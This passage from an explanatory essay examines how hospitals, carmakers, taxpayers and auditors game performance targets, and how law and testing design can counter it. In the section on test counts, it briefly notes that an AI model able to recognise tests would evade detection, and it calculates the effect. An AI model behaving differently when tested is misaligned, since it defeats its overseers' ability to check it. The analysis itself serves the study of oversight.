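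Their method starts from a graph of how long patients stayed, which has a large spike just before four hours. They assumed that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours or after 400 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve through those two groups to estimate how long everyone in between would have stayed without a target. Comparing the curve with the real graph showed how many patients the hospitals had moved from above four hours to below it.

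Finally, they worked out the death rate to expect among patients who left after three to four hours, given that some would otherwise have left later. The actual death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower, or about four fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients affected, a 14% reduction. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The affected patients left 21 minutes earlier on average, and those moved from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes earlier. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 21 minutes and 14%.

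Hospitals achieved this partly by gaming the target. They admitted 12% more of the affected patients to a ward but gave these extra patients almost no additional treatment there. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the extra admissions served largely to stop the clock. These admissions raised the government's costs by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, the target cost about $43,000 for each year of life it saved, slightly above the usual British limit for health spending and well below typical American ones.

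The extra admissions could also have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues looked for groups in which the target had different effects. Among patients with more serious diagnoses, the target shortened waits more and prevented more deaths, but did not increase admissions more. On days when wards had more room, it increased admissions more but did not prevent more deaths. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, though Gruber and colleagues say in a summary for VoxEU that this part of the evidence is not causal.

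The main result rests on the strong assumption that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthiest patients, fewer deaths would not show that the target saved lives. Gruber and colleagues tested for this and found no difference in age or in the risk of death predicted from patients' records. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too low. Nobody can rule out a difference that the records omit. But false departure times alone are unlikely to explain the result, since changing a recorded time does not affect whether a patient survives.

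### Surgeons' report cards

Waiting targets reward speed and only indirectly reward good treatment. New York tried to measure results directly. In 1989 it began to collect and publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and later by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted death rate of any US state. According to research that Bevan and Hamblin cite, patients did not move to the better hospitals, and most of the effort to improve came from hospitals that the state had named as poor performers.

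Surgeons can also improve their results by refusing dangerous cases. If about 2% of patients die, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year expects two deaths, and one more raises the rate from 2% to 3%. Figures that cover only patients who had surgery will not show whether surgeons are avoiding the sickest, because they leave out everyone who was refused.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying everyone over 65 who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published report cards, with other states before and after publication. After publication, bypass surgery went to healthier patients on average. Sicker patients were more likely to go to suitable hospitals, but their outcomes worsened and their treatment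 cost more. They concluded that report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues (1998), by contrast, found that elderly New Yorkers did not lose access to bypass surgery, and that deaths after the surgery fell faster in New York than nationally. The second finding covers only people who had the operation, a weakness that Dranove and colleagues designed their study to avoid. But the Dranove study ends in the mid-1990s, soon after publication began, so it can't show whether surgeons later became more willing to take difficult cases.

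### How risk adjustment can be gamed

Risk adjustment means correcting a hospital's results for how ill its patients were to begin with. It exists partly to stop doctors from avoiding sick patients. New York's formula is:

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate

A statistical model calculates the expected deaths from each patient's age and recorded illnesses. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people, four of them die, and the state average is 2%. If the expected number of deaths is four, the adjusted rate is 2%. If the hospital records more illnesses for the same 200 people and the expected number rises to five, the adjusted rate falls to 1.6%. The surgeon then appears to have improved by a fifth, even though the number of deaths is the same.

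This may have happened in New York. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of bypass patients whom hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991. They calculated that increases in recorded illness could explain about 40% of the fall in the adjusted death rate. Some of those records were probably accurate, because hospitals now had a reason to record lung disease they had once ignored. Auditors can check whether a diagnosis is accurate, but even an accurate one distorts the comparison if the hospital would not have recorded it the year before.

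A surgeon can also exploit what the model leaves out. Two patients may have identical records even though one is visibly frail. If the surgeon operates only on the stronger one, the model predicts more deaths than will occur.

### The US readmissions penalty

Since October 2012, under a law Congress passed in 2010, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of leaving. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) reported that the readmission rate for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015.

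Researchers have challenged this success in three ways.

Around the time readmission rates began to fall, a change to electronic claim forms let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker, which lowered risk-adjusted readmission rates. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found that accounting for the change removed 48% of the apparent decline. After a further correction, the penalised conditions did no better than their comparison groups. They concluded that the readmissions penalty either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed. Adjusted rates could fall in this way without any gaming, because the form had changed for all hospitals.

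A hospital can keep a returning patient in a bed "under observation", which Medicare counts as outpatient care and not as a readmission. These stays rose from 2.6% to 4.7% of discharges for the penalised conditions. Zuckerman and colleagues did not think this explained the fall in readmissions, because observation stays rose almost as much for other conditions, and hospitals where they rose more did not have larger falls in readmissions. But Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) counted every return to hospital between 2012 and 2015, including observation stays and emergency visits, and found that the total rose.

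A patient who dies at home after leaving hospital does not count as a readmission, so a hospital can lower its readmission rate by turning away someone who needs a bed. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied about eight million hospital stays and found that deaths after heart failure and pneumonia rose faster after the government announced the readmission penalty. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) looked at the same conditions and found no change in the trend. Deaths after heart failure were already rising before 2010, so whether the penalty appears to have increased them depends on how steeply a researcher assumes they would have kept rising.

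Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced larger and smaller penalties for readmissions. About half of the reduction in readmissions caused by the penalty came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Deaths after heart attacks fell. The penalty probably improved some care, though by less than the headline figures suggest, and nobody has established that it caused any deaths.

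### Why did some targets help patients?

LSE's summary of Bevan's research, *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, argues that targets with penalties work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, and fail when they measure only a proxy. LSE counts ambulance response times among the targets that work, which seems generous given how easily control rooms changed them.

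The four-hour target helped because a long wait in an emergency department is itself dangerous. A study of more than five million English patients, described in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain some of those deaths. Still, a hospital that really shortens waits has made patients at least somewhat safer. Readmissions are a weaker guide to safety, because a patient may return after a failed treatment or because a doctor sensibly brought them back.

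A measure can be close to the outcome and still distort care. Death is closer to what patients care about than waiting time, yet measuring death rates may have led New York surgeons to refuse people who needed operations. Emergency departments are less able to select patients because they have much less control over who arrives. The eye clinic's target also measured a real wait, but it counted only new patients, even though follow-up patients needed the same doctors.

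A second measure can expose this kind of trade-off. The eight-minute ambulance target was meant to save people whose hearts had stopped. Research in Scotland had found that 6% of these patients survived when an ambulance arrived within 14 minutes, and estimated that 8–10% would survive if it arrived within five to eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also counting how many patients regain a heartbeat. If response times improve but this number does not, officials should ask how the times improved and what happened to patients left out of both counts.

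### Targets and audits in 2026

The star ratings ended in 2005, but the four-hour target remains. The standard is still to meet the four-hour limit for 95% of patients, with a latest interim goal of 85% by 2028–29. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the NHS last met the 95% standard in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and rose to 74.9% by 2025–26.

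The share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, and in May 2026 an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors during any 24 hours. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* that more than 1.7 million patients waited over 12 hours. A four-hour target could contribute to such waits, because it gives a hospital little reason to hurry once a patient has passed four hours. The National Audit Office mainly blames full wards and delays in sending patients home. It wants the NHS to monitor patients' experience routinely, and found too little national information on whether people get the right treatment after admission.

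The government has promised that by July 2029 the NHS will again meet its standard of treating 92% of planned-care patients within 18 weeks. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) asks whether progress is stalling, and the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* judges that the NHS is unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals. The NHS met an interim target of 65% in March 2026, but HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* cites experts who attribute most of that month's improvement to a record number of patients leaving the list without a recorded treatment or decision.

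Many such removals are legitimate, as when a hospital deletes a duplicate or finds that it treated someone months ago and never recorded it. But hospitals also had a financial reason to look for patients to remove. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* (2026), a scheme to fund checks of waiting lists paid trusts £33 for each waiting-time clock they stopped above an agreed baseline. In a letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation, an MP put the payments for 2025–26 at £32.5 million, enough for nearly a million stopped clocks at that rate. The MP added that the health department does not hold a central count of the patients removed through these checks.

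The government denies manipulating the waiting list. In Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists*, the minister says that over 85% of removals result from patient care, but this figure includes patients who declined treatment and patients whom doctors decided not to treat, so not all of them were treated. The minister also says that unreported removals are below pre-pandemic levels, which is correct for the year as a whole. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) gives 3.18 million unreported removals out of 21.8 million in 2025–26, or just under 15%, while NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives 17% before the pandemic.

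An ordinary annual total also does not explain a record in the month the target fell due. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* says public data cannot show how many unreported removals were patients a hospital had already treated. NHS England planned to analyse the reasons in summer and autumn 2026. To settle the question, it would need to trace a sample of the people removed in March and check whether they still needed care.

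## Can the wording of a rule forbid gaming?

An English hospital that reached its waiting-time figure had met the target, however it got there. Under emissions law, a car must pass the test, and the manufacturer must also not fit anything that makes the pass misleading. Tax law has a comparable rule against schemes that obey every provision to the letter. Such rules let a regulator act against a party that met the measure, but someone has to decide what counts as cheating, and European courts were still arguing about this long after the cars were on the road.

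### The US definition of a defeat device

The current definition for cars, in the eCFR, consists of a prohibition and four exceptions. The prohibition has three parts:

- *"An auxiliary emission control device."* This is any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear "or any other parameter" in order to change how the emission controls work. Software and calibrations count as elements of design, so a manufacturer cannot argue that a few lines of code are not a device. EPA guidance had already included software in 1978.
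- *"Reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system."* The phrase concerns how well the controls work, so a device can be illegal even in a car that stays under the emission limit. The matching rule for heavy vehicles, eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2000), states the comparison explicitly: investigators compare the controls in normal use with their effectiveness during the official test. The better a vehicle does in the test, the more its manufacturer has to live up to on the road.
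- *"Reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use."* These words apply the prohibition to ordinary driving. They give no list of speeds or temperatures, so a manufacturer cannot look up where the prohibition stops and program the software to switch just beyond it.

The definition does not mention intent, which spares the EPA from having to prove what an engineer was thinking.

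The first exception covers conditions that the official tests "substantially" include. If a car's emission controls weaken in those conditions, the test measures the extra pollution, which counts toward the ordinary limit. The second covers devices needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, and the third covers devices that do only what is needed to start the engine. The fourth is for emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance that would otherwise lose power because it had run out of urea. These are the only exceptions, so a device cannot be justified by saving fuel or sparing the driver a trip to refill a tank. The second exception leaves the most room for argument, because it depends on an engineering judgement that the manufacturer is best placed to make.

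### The duty to disclose

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) requires a manufacturer applying for a US certificate to list every auxiliary emission control device in the car, state what each one senses and controls, and justify it. If a device weakens emission control, the manufacturer must also explain why it is not a defeat device.

A firm with a secret device will probably leave it off the list, as Volkswagen did, but the duty to list devices makes the firm much easier to prosecute once someone finds the device. EPA's *Notice of Violation* (2017) accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to declare at least eight devices in about 104,000 Jeeps and Ram trucks. One shut off exhaust recirculation at highway speed, and another did so on a timer. The EPA alleged only that some of the eight "may be" defeat devices. It did not need to allege more, because a certificate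 covers only vehicles that match the application. On this view, every vehicle was sold uncertified, with a penalty of up to $44,539 each. Fiat Chrysler therefore faced a theoretical maximum of about $4.6 billion before anyone had settled whether the devices were justified.

The duty also distinguishes firms that declare a doubtful device from firms that don't. A firm that declares one and argues for it may be wrong, but it has given the regulator a chance to reject the device.

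### How Europe's engine exception grew

The European Union's 2007 regulation defines a defeat device in almost the same words and has three exceptions. The first applies where a device is needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle".

Recirculated exhaust leaves deposits, especially when the air is cool, that can clog the valve controlling the flow. Manufacturers therefore programmed engines to recirculate less exhaust outside a range of temperatures, called a temperature window, and described this as protecting the engine. Clogging is a real engineering problem, but recirculation is one of the main ways to reduce NOx, and the exception now covered a large share of ordinary European driving.

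In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Volkswagen van bought in Austria in 2011. In 2017 Volkswagen updated the van's software to replace the original defeat device. The update kept exhaust gas recirculation fully working only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, recirculation fell steadily to zero and NOx emissions rose above the legal limit. Germany's vehicle authority had approved the update, but the court found that it contained another defeat device.

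The dealer, Auto Krainer, argued that every manufacturer of Euro 5 diesels used such a window. It also said that the software measured air entering the engine, which is about 5°C warmer than the air outside, so the true lower limit was 10°C outside. Germany's average annual temperature is 10.4°C, so even on the dealer's figures the van would have spent much of the year with weakened controls.

### How the court narrowed it

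The court had begun to close the exception in December 2020, in the *CLCV* case. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains that the court held that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify a defeat device. The court also held that a device that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road.

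In July 2022 the court first decided that "normal use" means real driving conditions in the EU, where temperatures below 15°C and roads above 1,000 metres are both normal. It then went through the exception almost word by word:

- *"Engine."* Other EU rules list the recirculation valve and the soot filter as pollution controls, separately from the engine. Protecting those parts is not in itself protecting the engine.
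- *"Damage."* The damage must be sudden and exceptional. Clogging is a foreseeable result of normal driving.
- *"And."* The device must protect the engine and also be necessary for safe operation, so the risk must be serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving.
- *"Need."* At the time of approval, no other technical solution may exist. High research costs, expensive parts or more frequent maintenance do not create a need.

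The court added that a device which operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions can never qualify for the exception, even if it meets all the other requirements, because otherwise the exception might apply more often than the prohibition.

Most of these readings have some support in the text, but an engineer reading it in 2008 could not have found the last one, the most-of-the-year limit. The court accepted that the exception "does not formally impose any further conditions". It derived the limit from the regulation's purpose of reducing NOx, and the limit does fit that purpose. Even the court's reading of "damage" was debatable. The German government pointed out that neither the English word nor the German *Beschädigung* implies anything sudden, and the court again relied largely on the regulation's purpose in reply.

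### Rulings since 2022

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide whether a particular car breaks it, which left room for dispute. According to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022), Volkswagen said its temperature windows remained lawful under the court's criteria because they began at 10°C rather than 15°C.

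The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) that a manufacturer remains liable for an illegal defeat device even if an authority approved the vehicle. National courts may reduce compensation by the benefit the buyer had from using the car, and may cap it at 15% of the price, provided that the sum is adequate for the loss.

English courts have reached different results for different manufacturers. In April 2020 the High Court ruled that Volkswagen had used a defeat device, which let 91,000 customers proceed with their claims (BNN Bloomberg, *Volkswagen Risks Diesel Claims Across EU After Top Court Ruling*, 2020). The trial of claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën ended in July 2026 with a judgment largely for the carmakers. Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* describes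 limited breaches, for which compensation is still possible. In October the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026).

### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities have dealt with literal compliance for much longer than emissions regulators have. A tax adviser can combine several provisions, each harmless alone, to produce a result that the legislature didn't want. If the legislature closes that gap, the adviser looks for another. Many countries have therefore passed a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer followed every specific provision.

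The UK passed its version in the Finance Act 2013. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and are "abusive", which means that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge thinks a scheme is unreasonable, the rule doesn't apply if a reasonable person could disagree.

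Under the Act, courts must consider whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme has contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law. Evidence that the tax authority, HMRC, had accepted a practice counts in the taxpayer's favour. HMRC has to prove that the scheme is abusive, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme in which a company rewarded its directors with gold that they quickly sold for cash. It concluded that this was not a reasonable course of action.

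The test is deliberately narrow. It covers schemes that hardly anyone outside the avoidance industry would defend, but not ordinary planning, such as saving into a pension, or aggressive schemes that have a respectable argument behind them. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 study led to the rule, warned that a broad version would make sensible planning uncertain unless HMRC also offered advance rulings, which would need a lot of staff. Canada broadened its rule in 2024 from transactions done primarily for a tax benefit to those with a tax benefit as one of their main purposes, and added a penalty.

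A double reasonableness test would easily have caught Volkswagen's original software. It would probably not have caught the temperature windows, because a national authority had approved at least one of them and, according to the dealer, the whole industry used them. A drafter who wants to protect firms from surprise has to accept that gaming may come to look reasonable once it is widespread.

### Precise rules or broad standards?

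Legal theorists call a precise command a rule and a broad one a standard. An outcome standard can take either form, as a rule such as "three feet from the track" or a standard such as "not a fire hazard." In their 2003 workshop article, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead cite the economist Kip Viscusi's view that regulators should state performance in numbers whenever they can. The case for this is strong where the number captures what matters, but a firm given a number also knows exactly how little it can do and still comply.

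In his 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, law professor Colin Diver compared three rules for keeping unsafe pilots out of airliners. The first forbids anyone over 60 to fly. The second forbids anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses a detailed formula based on medical results and experience. The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and misses sick ones of 50. The unreasonable-risk rule matches the purpose but leaves a pilot unsure whether to report for work. The formula may be both accurate and clear to an expert, but few others could use it. Diver concluded that no level of precision is best in every field, because the consequences of each kind of error vary.

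Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treated the choice between rules and standards as a question of when to decide what the law requires. A legislature that bans driving above 55 miles an hour decides in advance what is too fast, while one that bans driving at an "excessive" speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. A precise rule takes more work at the start but saves effort in every later case, so it is worth writing when the same situation recurs often. Gaming weakens this argument because a firm looking for gaps creates situations that the drafters did not study, which wastes some of their early work.

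John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules can be less certain than broad principles where the subject is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. Detailed rules multiply, and well-paid advisers use one to get around another. His best evidence came from nursing homes. Australian inspectors applying 31 broad outcome standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors applying hundreds of specific rules, partly because nobody could check hundreds of rules, so each inspector concentrated on different ones. However, agreement doesn't show that the inspectors were right. The Australian teams also discussed their ratings at length, which may partly explain why they agreed. New Zealand's building officials had equally broad wording but no such shared practice, and their decisions were inconsistent.

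Julia Black, who studied principles in British financial regulation, pointed out in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that firms afraid of punishment may treat all informal guidance as binding, so a broad principle can become as rigid as a detailed rule. Principles work best where firms and regulators trust each other's interpretations, and a firm that is gaming the rule has already damaged that trust.

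### A binding purpose with a precise test

Braithwaite proposed making the principle binding and the detailed rules only guidance on how to meet it. A firm that followed the guidance but defeated the principle would then break the law. US emissions law is stricter because both the test and the prohibition are binding.

The current rule on defeat devices in cars (reprinted in J. J. Keller, 2025) shows how a number can serve as evidence. The EPA has one carbon monoxide limit for its ordinary test at 68°F (20°C) and a higher one for a cold test at 20°F (−7°C). It may also test a car at temperatures in between, using a guideline set by a straight line between the two limits. If the limits were 4 grams per mile in the ordinary test and 10 in the cold one, the guideline at the midpoint would be 7.

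| Carbon monoxide at the halfway temperature | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7 or less | The result raises no suspicion, but does not prove that the car is clean |
| Above 7, up to 10 | The EPA may investigate, and the manufacturer must explain the result |
| Above 10 | The car counts as having a defeat device, without further investigation |

Emissions are harder to control in the cold, so a car that pollutes more on a mild day than the law allows on a freezing day probably has controls that switch off. For some other pollutants, such a result creates only a presumption, which the manufacturer can rebut with evidence. In each case, a high result can be enough to condemn a car, but a car with a low result can still violate the broad prohibition, so a manufacturer gains little by tuning its software to stay just within the limit.

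Much of the EPA rule's effect comes from putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Once the EPA selects a design for investigation, the manufacturer must show "to EPA's satisfaction" that the car does not unnecessarily weaken its emission controls in normal use, and must explain what its software does both during and outside the test. This is efficient because the firm wrote the software and knows the reason for each setting, whereas outside researchers had to work out how Volkswagen's software behaved from leaked documents and repair files. Missing evidence also counts against the party that could have kept it. However, an official who is never satisfied could block a sound product, so a firm needs a way to appeal. The UK tax rule puts the burden on HMRC instead, which suits a rule covering millions of taxpayers who may know less tax law than HMRC does.

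A closed list of exceptions prevents firms from inventing new ones, but they can still stretch those on the list. Europe's list had only three, and firms stretched one of them. The drafters could have included the court's later conditions in the 2007 text: an immediate hazard, no alternative technology, and a limit on how much of the year the device may operate. They could also have restricted the exception to devices declared in advance. The EU began requiring detailed declarations of this kind in 2016.

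### The fair-notice objection

People should be able to know what the law forbids before it punishes them. A broad prohibition on defeating a rule's purpose makes this difficult, especially when a court works out the details years later. It may also deter firms from useful designs whose legality is unclear, and it gives officials a chance to favour some firms over others.

US courts take the objection seriously, and can reject a penalty when the regulator's interpretation of a rule is correct but too surprising. In 1995 a federal appeals court considered a $25,000 EPA fine against General Electric for its handling of toxic chemicals from old electrical transformers. The judges accepted the EPA's reading of its own rule but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have worked out that reading from the text.

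The objection is weaker when a firm knows it is close to breaking the rule. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a rule that required drivers carrying explosives to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable". After one of its trucks exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people, the company argued that the rule was too vague to enforce. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing into it. The requirement that prosecutors prove the company acted knowingly also supported the ruling.

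A regulator can also give notice outside the text of the rule, through published examples or advance rulings, as long as firms describe their designs honestly when they ask. A legislature can separate correction from punishment. For its first three years, the UK tax rule had no penalty of its own, and HMRC only took back the tax advantage. Parliament added a penalty of up to 60% in 2016. Recalling a car or refusing to certify the next model similarly protects the public without treating the manufacturer as a criminal.

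Temperature windows are the hard case, because an authority had examined and approved at least one. For these, limited compensation for buyers, which the 2025 ruling allows, seems fairer than a large fine. Volkswagen's original software doesn't raise this difficulty, because the company hid it from the regulators who could have told it whether the software was legal.

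## What can testing and inspection prove?

A ban on gaming deters a firm only if the firm thinks it may get caught. The United States had prohibited defeat devices for decades when Volkswagen began selling its diesels there, but the official tests could not detect them.

### When does cheating pay?

A firm that cares only about money will cheat when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a firm would gain $100 million by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. It would pay a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty has to exceed $1 billion for cheating to lose money. If the law only makes a caught firm hand back the $100 million, cheating still earns it $90 million on average.

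The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) bases a theory of law enforcement on this kind of calculation. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders then differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, not in their basic motives. Many firms and hospitals behave better than this, but a drafter has to plan for those that don't.

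In this calculation, doubling the penalty deters as well as doubling the chance of detection, and it is cheaper because a legislature can raise a fine without hiring inspectors. But a company worth $500 million cannot pay $1 billion, so the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter it. Penalties also tend to arrive late. If a firm expects to pay in ten years and discounts the future at 8% a year, a $1 billion penalty is worth about $460 million today. A 10% chance of paying that costs the firm $46 million, less than half of what it gains by cheating. Regulators also make mistakes, and if they wrongly penalize 1% of honest firms, each honest firm faces an expected loss of $10 million.

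Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment, though no prominent theory explained why. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews later research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. That research concerns crime in general, and a company with a legal department may weigh a distant fine more carefully than a burglar does. Still, both the arithmetic and the evidence favour spending effort on detection.

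Regulators rarely know how likely they are to catch cheating, because they have no record of the cheating they missed. They can estimate part of that likelihood from how they test.

### How many tests does it take?

Suppose a product fails in a tenth of the conditions it meets in use. A tester who picks one condition at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 20 random tests all miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. Rarer failures need far more tests:

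| Share of conditions in which the product fails | Chance that 20 random tests all miss it | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The figures in the table apply only if each test is an independent random sample of the conditions of real use. Twenty runs of the same fixed driving cycle count as one sample, however closely the results agree.

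It also assumes that the product behaves the same way in a test as in use. If a product or an AI model can recognise every test, no number of tests will find the problem. Recognising only some of the tests still makes the problem much harder to find. If a product that fails in a tenth of conditions recognises three tests out of four, each test has only a 2.5% chance of finding the failure. Twenty tests then miss it 60% of the time, and the tester needs 119 tests instead of 29. Disguising the tests would help as much as running four times as many.

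### Random, secret and in-use testing

*Random selection* stops a party from choosing what is measured. A manufacturer that picks the car for the laboratory can send a prepared one, but it can't prepare every car that a regulator might pick from the road. A random sample also lets the regulator estimate how common a fault is among all the cars, which it can't do with a sample of cars it already suspected.

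Random inspection is a poor way to catch the worst offenders. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

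But the regulator's information about the plants was poor. Targeting can only find offenders who already look suspicious, and Volkswagen's cars looked clean in every official test. A regulator therefore has good reason to target most of its inspections but choose some at random, to find problems it doesn't suspect.

*Secrecy* keeps people from preparing for a test or inspection. If English hospitals had not known which days officials would measure waits, they could not have brought in extra staff for those days. Secrecy does little against a defeat device, though, because the software detects the test while it is under way.

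*In-use testing* deals more directly with products that recognize tests, as it did with the diesel cars, because there is no separate test to detect. The results are harder to compare, since traffic and weather vary, and they come after the product is on sale. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator in Gujarat, in western India, has had plants install monitors that send it live readings of their particulate emissions. A continuous monitor measures emissions whenever the plant is running, but someone still has to check that the plant's operators haven't tampered with it.

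As with cladding fires, in-use testing is almost no help against an accident that might occur once in a thousand years.

### Unpredictable checks and visits in person

In their study of English hospital targets, Bevan and Hood thought that specifying in advance exactly what officials would measure, and how, almost invited gaming. To make gaming harder, officials could instead publish their procedures beforehand and the details afterwards. Drivers, for example, may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them. This partly answers the fair-notice objection, because everyone still knows what the law requires, even if they don't know exactly how compliance will be checked.

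A check that works well on old data may fail once people know its details. Harold Shipman was a doctor who murdered his patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths in doctors' practices, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it, while innocent doctors with unlucky figures would have come under suspicion.

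Bevan and Hood also wanted to fill what they called the "audit hole", the lack of any systematic check on the hospitals' own figures. They favoured a separate body to check performance data. Ministers had little reason to investigate, because an audit could only undermine the good results they were reporting. Similarly, Soviet officials who supervised factories depended on the same output figures as the factory directors, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it.

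Their last proposal was to send people to look, partly through random visits. A visitor can ask about things that nobody thought to measure. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia got a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit. At a hospital in Bristol in the 1990s, staff were distressed by the number of children dying after heart surgery, and an inspector who talked to them might have learned of the problem. The star ratings would not have shown it, because they did not count those deaths.

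Bevan and Hood expected these measures to reduce gaming but not end it, and they had no trial evidence for any of them. A few years later, economists in Gujarat tested an unpredictable audit of the data, together with a change in who paid the auditor.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits and many credit ratings. As safeguards, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking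 all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
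- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report showed.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

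Rechecking 20% of readings with repeat visits is likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many of them. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a repeat visit, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance that none will be rechecked.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, with 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch does not prove that an auditor misreported, but this variation would not make readings cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

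Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where 14% of the colleges' readings fell.

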